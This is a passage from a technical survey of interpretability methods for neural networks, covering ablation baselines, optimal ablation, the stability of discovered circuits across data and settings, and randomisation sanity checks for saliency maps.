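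Zhang and Nanda repeated this kind of experiment in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. They either added noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, or replaced the subject with a similar one, turning "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in". They then restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly noticeable with token replacement. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the more concentrated result.

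The two methods also detected different attention heads in GPT-2 small on 500 indirect object prompts. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the output metric, each method detected six of the 13 heads in the main classes of the known circuit, but not the same six.

Zhang and Nanda then looked for signs that noise was disrupting the model as well as removing information. GPT-2 small has heads that copy a name to the output, and on normal prompts these heads gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, the heads kept the same attention pattern with the names' roles reversed. When they added noise, the heads split their attention between the right name (0.26) and the wrong one (0.21). They then restored the heads that normally steer the copying.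 This fully recovered the logit difference after the name swap (1.04 of the original), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, but it is what we would expect if noise had also introduced misleading signals by other routes.

The output metric also mattered. Zhang and Nanda tested the claim about the subject's last token by dividing the total effect at that token by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens.

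| How the prompt was changed | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token is more than four times as important in one cell and less important than the middle tokens in another.

Probability also can't fall below zero, which is why Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two heads that push against the right answer in the indirect object task. After token replacement, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no restored head could lower it by more than 0.03. The threshold for detecting a harmful head was a drop of 0.027, and the missed head produced a drop of 0.022. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005 and they detected neither harmful head. They detected both when they used the logit difference, which has no such lower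 limit.

Based on this evidence, Zhang and Nanda recommended token replacement and the logit difference. Their 2023 experiments used models of up to six billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size in later models. The floor on probability applies to any model, because a probability cannot be negative.

### The constant that does the least damage

Token replacement needs a suitable pair of prompts, which some tasks lack. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts every later token by one place, so patching would put the value for "a" where the value for "city" belongs. Changing the order of two directions or misspelling a word causes a similar problem.

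Their alternative, optimal ablation, follows from their question of how well the model could have done without the component's information. Let M(X) be the full model's output on a random input X, M(X, *r*) its output when the component's value is fixed at *r*, and L a loss that measures how far apart two outputs are. The expected loss for a fixed replacement is

g(*r*) = E[L(M(X, *r*), M(X))].

The optimal constant *r*\* is the value that minimizes g. The full model has zero loss when compared with itself, so g(*r*\*) is also the loss gap between the ablated model and the full one.

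No other total ablation can have a smaller gap. To prove this, suppose another method draws its replacement R at random, independently of the input.

1. Its gap is E[L(M(X, R), M(X))].
2. Suppose R happens to equal *r*. Because R is independent of X, this tells us nothing about X, so the expected loss is just g(*r*).
3. Averaging over all possible draws gives a gap of E[g(R)].
4. By definition, g(*r*\*) ≤ g(*r*) for every *r*. An average of g can't be lower than its smallest value, so g(*r*\*) ≤ E[g(R)].

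Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which R is constant. The proof does not cover partial ablations, because step 2 fails when the replacement depends on the input. For example, adding a tiny amount of noise can produce a gap close to zero, but only because it deletes almost nothing.

We can check the theorem on the squared toy model, (3*a* + *b*)². Suppose *b* is always 1, while *a* is 1 on half the inputs and 3 on the rest, so the output is 16 or 100. The loss is the squared difference from the original output.

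| Replacement for *a* | Output after ablation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 5,013 |
| Value on a random input | 16 or 100 | 3,528 |
| Mean, 2 | 49 | 1,845 |
| Optimal constant, about 2.2 | 58 | 1,764 |
| Value on the opposite kind of input | 100 or 16, always wrong | 7,056 |

The optimal constant makes the model output 58, halfway between the two right answers. Always inserting the opposite value does the most damage, although it removes no more information about *a* than the optimal constant does.

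If the rest of the model is linear and the loss is squared error, the mean is the optimal constant. Asiaee derives a more general formula by approximating the loss near each original value with a quadratic. If gₛ is the slope of the loss on input *s*, hₛ its curvature and *a*ₛ the component's original value, the best constant is (Σhₛ*a*ₛ − Σgₛ) / Σhₛ. Inputs where the loss curves sharply count for more. The approximation is only accurate near the original values, and in the toy example it gives a constant of 2.72 and a loss of 2,447, worse than using the mean. Li and Janson instead search for the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

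One study tested six kinds of ablation on all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object task and measuring the loss by KL divergence. The counterfactual input replaces the names with different, randomly chosen ones. The "counterfactual mean" averages a component's output over many such inputs.

| Ablation | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
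|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The optimal constant contains no information about the current input, so Li and Janson attribute any extra loss under another total ablation to spoofing. By this measure, spoofing accounts for about eight-ninths of the loss added by zero ablation and two-thirds of the loss added by mean ablation for the median component.

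They use the last column to check their method, since they consider counterfactual ablation the best of the older measures when good pairs exist. Optimal ablation gives the ranking closest to that of counterfactual ablation, without needing any pairs. Zero ablation, with a correlation of 0.590, ranks many components differently. Still, agreement between two methods doesn't establish that either ranking is right. The average gap under counterfactual ablation is more than eight times the average under optimal ablation, even though the two are close for the median component. A minority of components must therefore have far larger gaps under counterfactual ablation. These may well be the heads that handle names, because giving them a value from another sentence inserts a wrong name.

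Li and Janson also studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with either noise or an optimal constant. They then restored five attention layers at a time at the last token of the prompt. Restoring a group of layers recovered at most 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant and 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Noise therefore made the differences between layers smaller here, whereas it had made the peak sharper in Zhang and Nanda's study of MLP layers.

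### Is the smallest gap the right target?

A small gap doesn't always mean a small contribution. Suppose a head makes the model more likely to produce a person's name, whichever name it is. Every answer in the indirect object task is a name, so the head might write the same vector on every prompt. An optimal constant could then replace the head exactly, and the head would score zero, even though without that vector the model might answer "a friend" or "the shopkeeper". Mean ablation over the task's prompts would also miss the contribution. Zero ablation would detect it, but the score would also include any spoofing that the zero caused.

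The score of zero is still correct for Li and Janson's question. The head's output doesn't vary within the task, so it carries no information about which prompt the model was given. To learn why the model produces a name at all, we need inputs where a name is sometimes the wrong continuation. A baseline averaged over ordinary text would also assign the head some importance, because in most ordinary text a name isn't the right continuation at every point. The choice of inputs used to compute a mean or an optimal constant is therefore a separate assumption, and researchers should report it alongside the kind of ablation.

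Li and Janson acknowledge that tuning the constant might also activate a mechanism that the model didn't previously use for the task. The ablated component would then look dispensable because the new mechanism compensates for its loss. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many spare mechanisms would waste capacity. That is plausible, but how much redundancy trained networks contain has to be measured. Optimal ablation also doesn't remove all spoofing. If a component always conveys strong and exact information, there may be no constant that hedges between the possible inputs.

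Zero ablation can also make a group of components look better than it is. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested small groups of heads by setting all the other heads to zero, and warns that a group may do well partly because the removed heads had been interfering with it. The choice of ablation can also affect which attribution method seems best. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods did well when the test replaced components with their values on other inputs, but much less well when it set them to zero.

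### A pattern that survived three ablations

Some conclusions don't depend on the choice of baseline. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) reported that language models use largely separate sets of neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each of 46 tasks, they used attribution patching to score neurons by importance and selected the top 0.1% of those with positive scores. They then ablated one task's neurons while the model worked on a different task. If the model is modular, this should do more harm when both tasks belong to the same domain.

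Their main experiments used counterfactual ablation. For one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, they repeated the test with mean and zero ablation. Each cell below gives the average percentage-point drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain, then on tasks in other domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
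| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

In all 12 cells, the drop is larger within the domain than outside it. Han and colleagues also compared each within-domain drop with the drop on the same domain's tasks when they ablated other domains' neurons. The within-domain drop was always larger, although for social reasoning under counterfactual ablation the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.066).

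The sizes of the drops vary much more between ablation methods. Ablating formal-reasoning neurons lowers performance by 32.9 points with one method and 6.2 with another. The largest within-domain drop is in formal reasoning under counterfactual and mean ablation, but in language under zero ablation. Zero ablation does less damage than mean ablation in two of the four domains, so it isn't consistently harsher. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the domains rely on different neurons, but it doesn't establish how much any domain depends on its neurons.

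Han and colleagues expected counterfactual ablation to cause the largest drops because it pushes the model towards the wrong answer, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The way Han and colleagues selected neurons probably adds to the difference, because attribution patching approximates counterfactual ablation and so favours the neurons for which that ablation does the most damage. They also used the same sets of neurons in all three tests. Their check shows that the pattern holds for those neurons under each ablation, but scores based on a mean or zero baseline might have selected different ones.

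## How stable are circuits when the method or the data change?

Most studies of internal components then use their scores to select a circuit. This adds a difficulty, because each connection must be either in the circuit or out of it.

### From scores to a circuit

A connection is the link through which one component's output reaches one later component. Patching a head changes what every later component receives from it, while patching a connection changes what a single receiver gets. Méloux and colleagues, who count 32,491 possible connections in GPT-2 small, treat circuit discovery as a form of statistical estimation with three steps:

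1. Score each connection *e* on each pair of inputs. The score S(*e*, *x*, *x*′) is the change in the output metric when the connection carries its value from the counterfactual input *x*′ instead of its value from *x*.
2. Average the scores. The target is μₑ = E[S(*e*, *x*, *x*′)], the average over every pair the task could contain, but researchers can only average over the pairs in their dataset.
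3. Select the circuit, for example by keeping every connection whose average exceeds a threshold.

The third step can turn small changes in the averages into large changes in the circuit. Suppose the threshold is 1, and two datasets from the same population give these averages for six connections:

| Dataset | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
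| Second | 5.1 | 2.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.1 |

No average changes by more than 0.2, but the first circuit is {A, B, C, D} and the second is {A, B, E, F}. They share two of the six connections that appear in either circuit, so their Jaccard index is 0.33.

Shifts of this size are common. If a connection's score has a mean of 1 and a coefficient of variation of 1 across inputs, its average over 100 inputs has a standard error of 1/√100, or 0.1. Errors of that size are too small to remove A or B from the circuit, but which of the other four are included depends on chance.

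### EAP and EAP-IG

Exact scores take two forward passes for every connection on every input, which comes to about 6.5 million passes for GPT-2 small and 100 pairs of sentences. Researchers therefore usually rely on edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies the gradient shortcut to connections. The EAP score of the connection from component *u* to component *v* is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥL(*x*),

where zᵤ is *u*'s output on the original input, z′ᵤ is its output on the counterfactual input, and ∇ᵥL(*x*) is the gradient of the output metric L with respect to *v*'s input. The first factor measures how far patching would move the signal, and the second measures how strongly the metric responds to small changes where the signal arrives.

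Like plain gradients on pixels, EAP can give a score of zero to a connection that matters. Suppose the metric equals *h* when *h* is below 1 and stays at 1 when *h* is larger. Suppose also that *h* comes entirely from *u*, and is 3 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching the connection lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the exact effect is −1. But the gradient at *h* = 3 is zero, so the EAP score is also zero.

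Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov proposed a remedy in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). They combined EAP with integrated gradients to make EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over *m* blends of the two inputs:

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ × (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(*x*′ + (k/m)(*x* − *x*′)), for k = 0, 1, …, m − 1.

Here *x* and *x*′ are the token embeddings of the two inputs, and *m* is usually 5. If *h* changes in proportion to the blend, it takes the values 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4 in the example. The gradient is 1 at the first two values and 0 at the other three, so it averages 0.4. Multiplying this by the change of −3 gives −1.2, which is much closer to −1. More steps would bring the estimate closer still.

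In a real network, extra steps don't remove all of the error. A blended input changes the value of every component at once, whereas an exact patch changes one connection and holds the rest of the run's inputs fixed. Researchers also use variants that blend the internal activations instead of the inputs, or that average the gradient at only the two ends, and each gives a different estimate of the same effect.

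### One circuit, many scores

Even a fixed circuit can look good or bad depending on how researchers test it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any ablation test of a circuit:

- the size of the units, such as heads, neurons or learned features
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or complete paths from input to output
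- the replacement value
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a run on a corrupted input
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. The last two choices determine what counts as success. For instance, damaging the circuit in a normal run should destroy the behaviour, while damaging everything else should leave it intact.

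Miller and colleagues' main test case was the indirect object circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference when they ablated whole components outside it, using average values and respecting the token positions that the circuit specifies. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they ablated connections instead of components, and lower scores when they ablated at every position. Scores were also lower with values from randomly drawn prompts than with averages, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole components.

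Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections at particular token positions, and the test that most closely matches this description gave a median score well above 100%.

A circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage recovered. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Calculating percentages first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives substantially higher scores for their circuit. Averaging percentages also lets a few prompts dominate, because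 a percentage can become enormous when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Miller and colleagues found some prompts with recoveries of tens of thousands of percent.

Scores varied between prompts even without the outliers. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. When the right answer was "Mary", recovery was also higher for sentences that began "John and Mary" than for those that began "Mary and John".

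Another of their cases was a circuit in Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Replacing every component's value with its average gave about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Replacing every value with the one for another athlete gave 0%, because the other athlete always played a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% when the components outside it were replaced in this second way. This looks like the spoofing that Li and Janson describe, since those components were supplying evidence for a wrong answer. The result doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to locate the recall of facts, not to find everything the model needs.

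### A connection that carries only position

Without knowing the true circuit, researchers can't easily tell which of these tests is right, so Miller and colleagues used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such model reads a string of letters and, at each position, outputs the proportion of letters so far that are *x*. For the string y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

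The working parts are the input, the first MLP block and an attention head in the second layer. The head receives information from the MLP block and directly from the input. The model uses the direct connection only for the position of each letter.

Suppose we test the direct connection by replacing its value with the one from the string z, w, w, y, x. The third letter is still in third place, so the head receives the same positions as before and the output doesn't change. We would therefore leave the connection out of the circuit. If we set its value to zero instead, the head loses the positions and the output changes, so we would include the connection.

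Arthur Conmy and colleagues had earlier scored three automatic discovery methods that used or approximated resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to ablate single connections, as the third, ACDC, already did, and scored all three against the resampling circuit instead. All three recovered it perfectly.

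Both circuits are correct, because they correspond to different definitions of the task, only one of which includes working out the positions. Researchers face the same choice in the indirect object task, where zero ablation includes the components that make the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation over similar sentences leaves them out. Miller and colleagues conclude that a best circuit is defined only once the researcher has specified the ablation and the metric as well as the prompts.

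### A hundred versions of the same dataset

Once a researcher has fixed those choices, drawing another sample of sentences doesn't change the question, so any change in the circuit is sampling error. Méloux and colleagues measured this error for EAP-IG in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. They used the indirect object task, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than, in which the model has to give a year later than the one in the prompt.

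In GPT-2 small, on the indirect object and Greater-Than tasks, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score across inputs was often close to half its mean, a coefficient of variation of about 0.5. With EAP, the coefficient often exceeded 1. Because the exact scores involve no approximation, their spread reflects real differences in how much a connection matters from one sentence to another. The extra spread under EAP comes from the gradient estimate.

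Neither figure alone makes an average unreliable. With 100 inputs, a coefficient of variation of 0.5 gives a standard error of 5% of the mean, and a coefficient of 1 gives 10%. The risk comes from the selection step, which involves thousands of connections, many with similar averages.

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure the effect on whole circuits. They made 100 datasets by drawing with replacement from the original one, ran the full procedure on each, and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. They also tried new datasets from the same generator and, for two of the three tasks, paraphrased prompts. The last column gives the circuit error under the bootstrap, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

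| Task and model | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Jaccard, paraphrase | Circuit error, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Indirect object, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
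| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 | 0.440 |

An average of 0.561 means that two circuits of equal size typically share about 72% of their connections. The perfect score for agreement in GPT-2 slightly inflates this average, because it comes from a circuit with a single connection. Without it, the bootstrap average falls to 0.50. On the five rows that include paraphrasing, the averages are 0.43 for the bootstrap and 0.80 for paraphrasing.

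Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than its individual connections are to sampling noise. But new datasets changed the circuits far less than the bootstrap did, when the two should have had similar effects, because a bootstrap average varies about as much as the average of a fresh sample of the same size. The circuit error differed too, at 0.15 with new datasets and 0.66 with the bootstrap on the indirect object task in Llama. The two conditions probably differed in something besides the sampling, perhaps the size of the datasets, so the gap between 0.561 and 0.799 is weak evidence about wording.

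The circuit errors also limit what we can learn from the Llama results. On two of the three tasks, the circuits disagree with the full model on roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of inputs. A procedure that fails to find a working circuit may well fail differently each time, which tells us little about how stable a good circuit would be. GPT-2's indirect object circuit gives better evidence, with an error of 0.11 and an overlap of 0.67. Méloux and colleagues also conclude that stability gets worse in larger models. The agreement task can't test this because GPT-2's circuit for it is trivial, and on the indirect object task the larger models' circuits are also much less faithful.

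### Changing the settings

The same study compared seven configurations of the discovery procedure on fixed data. The configurations differed in the gradient estimate, the replacement value, and whether scores were combined across inputs by sum or median. Méloux and colleagues then measured each circuit's overlap with a typical one, which they call the median circuit. In Llama Instruct, the overlap was as low as 0.071 on the indirect object task and 0.086 on Greater-Than.

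The 0.071 deserves little weight. The seven indirect object circuits have only 3 to 12 connections, and their predictions differ from the full model's on 69% to 82% of inputs. In circuits this small, a single connection can change the Jaccard index a lot. The circuit from plain EAP has three connections, two of which are also in the six-connection median circuit, but the index is only 2/7, or 0.286.

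The Greater-Than result is more troubling. One circuit has 10 connections and the median circuit has 28, so the index could be at most 0.36. It is 0.086, which means the two circuits share only three connections. Yet they did about equally well on the test that was supposed to identify the right circuit, with errors of 0.20 and 0.19.

The indirect object results for GPT-2 small give a more detailed picture, since all the circuits there have errors between 0.10 and 0.14:

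| Gradient estimate | How scores combine | Replacement value | Connections | Overlap with the median circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | Sum | Counterfactual | 20 | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | Median | Counterfactual | 20 | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | Sum | Mean | 20 | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | Sum | Mean at each position | 21 | 0.783 |
| Gradient at the two ends | Sum | Counterfactual | 19 | 0.696 |
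| EAP | Sum | Counterfactual | 12 | 0.391 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | Sum | Counterfactual | 5 | 0.042 |

Switching from sums to medians, or from counterfactual values to means, did not change the circuit, but changing the gradient estimate changed it a lot. The estimates are meant to approximate the same quantity, so most of this disagreement is estimation error rather than a difference in what they measure. Nine of EAP's 12 connections are in the median circuit, but only one of the five connections in the last row is.

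That last circuit still has an error of 0.10, as low as any in the table, and a single connection is enough to get an error of 0.06 on the agreement task. Either the model has several routes to the answer, or circuit error is too easy a test to distinguish good circuits from poor ones.

The circuit found also depends on the strength of the intervention. Méloux and colleagues made counterfactuals by adding noise to GPT-2's token embeddings at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5, and the overlap between circuits varied most at an amplitude of around 0.2. As the first section explained, changing the amplitude changes the question being asked, but a researcher who picks one amplitude out of habit may not notice that a slightly different one gives a different circuit.

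### Better estimates and mixed tasks

If the gradient estimate causes much of the instability, a better estimate should reduce it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports such a reduction with a new method, CEAP, tested on the same three tasks in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. Under resampling, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another more than EAP-IG's did. They were also about as faithful, so CEAP didn't become stable by choosing connections irrelevant to the task.

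The same study found that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, so it scored each template separately. An average over a mixed dataset may therefore not correspond to any single mechanism, and its value would then change with the mix of templates in the sample.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) divided tasks into variants with 600 prompts each, used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, and tested each circuit on the other variants of the same task. The circuits transferred faithfully in fewer than half of the pairs of variants. For some pairs, neither variant's circuit could explain the model's behaviour on the other variant. These results fit poorly with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing, although a paraphrase may be a smaller change than a new variant.

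A larger sample makes the average over a mixture of sentences more precise, but that average still may not describe how the model handles any one of them.

### Reuse from one input to the next

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani find a separate circuit for each input, instead of averaging scores, and ask how much the circuits have in common. They used 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the indirect object task and science questions. They tested five models with up to four billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

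For each example *i*, the circuit Cᵢ contains the top 10% of components by score. The task's circuit S contains every component that appears in at least half of the example circuits. Reuse is the average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|, the share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit. With EAP-IG, median reuse was 88.6% when the components were attention heads and MLP blocks, and 3.9% when they were individual neurons in the MLP blocks.

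Both numbers need careful interpretation. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks, so each example's circuit has 24 of them, and with EAP-IG nearly all of these are MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, and any two selections of 24 from 26 must share at least 22, so reuse of around 90% is almost unavoidable. For neurons, the cut-off at half the examples is strict. A neuron that appears in 45% of the circuits adds nothing to reuse, although it would appear in only 10% by chance. Stricter cut-offs also lower reuse for heads and blocks, which drops to an average of 38.5% with EAP-IG if a component has to appear in every example's circuit.

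High reuse doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. When Li and Subramani ablated a task's own circuit of heads and blocks, accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points more than when they ablated another task's circuit. For circuits of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three heads, one of which mostly attended to the token that marks the beginning of the text. The circuits of heads and blocks were therefore more consistent than the circuits of neurons, but less specific to a task.

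They repeated the analysis with relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies the same difference in activations by a modified gradient that treats quantities such as the attention pattern as fixed. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Changing the method thus changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

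The crowding of MLP blocks in Gemma inflates the 0.56, since some of Gemma's circuits for unrelated tasks are identical. The 0.23 may also partly reflect a difference in what the two methods measure. RelP takes its gradient on the corrupted input, which corresponds to repairing a corrupted run, while EAP-IG averages over blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores on the same example is only 0.36, so the selection step does not explain all of the disagreement.

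The contrast between large and small units is more robust. It appeared with both methods and persisted when mean ablation replaced zero ablation. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under the two ablations correlated at 0.97 for heads and blocks. For neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP. However, this check changed only how the circuits were tested, not how they were found.

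Li and Subramani also followed reuse through the training of OLMo-2-1B, a model with public checkpoints. They counted a component as reused only if it appeared in the circuits of at least 95% of the examples. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens of training, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. Most of the later decline came between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens, and reuse stayed below about 26% for the rest of the main training run. Accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks was near chance for most of the main run, so a circuit can evidently be consistent across inputs before the model can do the task.

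### Is there a stable core?

Counting connections may exaggerate the instability. In the table of six connections at the start of this section, A and B belong to both circuits and account for 79% of each circuit's total score. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measures treat all connections as equal and could miss a stable core of connections when the others change.

One study generated 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small while varying the data and the settings together. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible connections ever appeared, so the procedure was far from random. But only 94 of those appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and just a few in more than 80%.

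*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) makes the strongest case for a stable core. It ran ACDC, which ablates connections one after another, under five input conditions and on three independent samples of the data. In three Pythia models, 60% to 82% of the connections common to all five conditions appeared in all three samples, compared with about 1% of the connections found in only one condition. Some of this contrast is expected, because a connection that has already survived five conditions is likely to survive another sample. The common connections also gave the right token 72% to 107% of the probability that the full circuit gave it, which is stronger evidence for a core.

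Other models show a similar pattern. In vision transformers, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that 34.5% of connections appeared in at least 90% of repeated runs, and that circuits became steadily more stable as the dataset grew, as expected if sampling error causes the instability. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used circuits to build steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. Redrawing the examples gave an overlap between connections of 0.77 for one behaviour and 0.58 for another, but the vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Each vector averages over many features, so replacing a few of them hardly changes it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) likewise found that circuits differed from prompt to prompt, but that the most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often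 as a random feature.

A connection can recur without being important, though. *CIRCUS* (2026) built circuits under 25 configurations and found that the connections present in all of them had, on average, about 70 times the influence score of those present in only one. This result is almost guaranteed, because a connection with a high score passes any reasonable threshold. When *CIRCUS* compared a connection's stability with the measured effect of ablating it, the rank correlation was only 0.29.

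Li and Subramani give a clearer counterexample, from the indirect object task in Gemma 2 2B. They found 256 learned features that were each in the circuits of at least half the examples. Ablating all 256 left the model's accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top features instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between sentences.

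## Do attributions change when trained weights are replaced by random ones?

Li and Subramani's shared features were stable because they reflected the sentence template. An attribution can similarly be stable because it mostly reflects the input or the network's architecture, and hardly depends on anything the network learned. To check for this, researchers replace the trained weights with random ones and compute the attribution again. A random network has learned nothing, so whatever looks the same in both attributions can't be evidence of what the trained network learned.

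### The randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a widely used test. A saliency map is a picture of the attribution scores of an image's pixels. They randomised the weights in three ways:

- Full randomisation replaces every weight at once.
- Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and works down towards the input, with a new map after each step.
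- Single-layer randomisation replaces one layer's weights and leaves the others as trained.

Their largest network was Inception v3, an image classifier, where the cascade took 17 steps. They compared each new map with the original using the Spearman rank correlation, for both signed and absolute scores. They also used two measures of visual similarity, one for local structure and one for edge directions.

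Plain gradients and GradCAM both changed. GradCAM makes a coarse map from the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation did not change, even when every weight was random. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and GradCAM maps together, also did not change.

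With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps of the cascade, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. The networks were no more accurate than chance on new images, yet their integrated gradients maps still showed a clear digit, so an analyst could have mistaken these maps for sensible explanations.

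### Why the outline survives

A linear model explains the mixed results. If f(*x*) = *w*·*x*, the gradient is the weight vector *w* for every image. Replacing *w* with an unrelated random vector therefore produces a new gradient map whose correlation with the original is about zero.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both give pixel *i* the score *wᵢxᵢ*. Black pixels therefore score zero whatever the weights are, as in the killer whale example. (Adebayo and colleagues' formula for integrated gradients has an extra factor of ½. This looks like a mistake, since the scores would then add up to only half the change in output, but it doesn't affect rank correlations.)

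We can calculate how much similarity this creates for a large image in which a share *q* of the pixels are black and the rest are white, with the value 1. We rank the pixels by absolute score, give tied pixels their average rank, and scale the ranks to run from 0 to 1.

1. The black pixels tie at the bottom, with a rank of *q*/2. The white pixels fill the ranks from *q* to 1.
2. The difference between the two groups produces a variance of *q*(1 − *q*)/4. Both maps share it, because the same pixels are black in both.
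3. The order among the white pixels adds a variance of (1 − *q*)³/12. The maps don't share this part, because it depends on the weights.
4. The correlation is the shared variance divided by the total, which simplifies to 3*q* / (1 + *q* + *q*²).

If four-fifths of the pixels are black, the correlation without signs is 0.98, even though the two sets of weights have nothing in common. With signs, about half of the white pixels rank above the black ones and half below. The white and black pixels then have the same average rank, so the shared variance disappears and the correlation is about zero.

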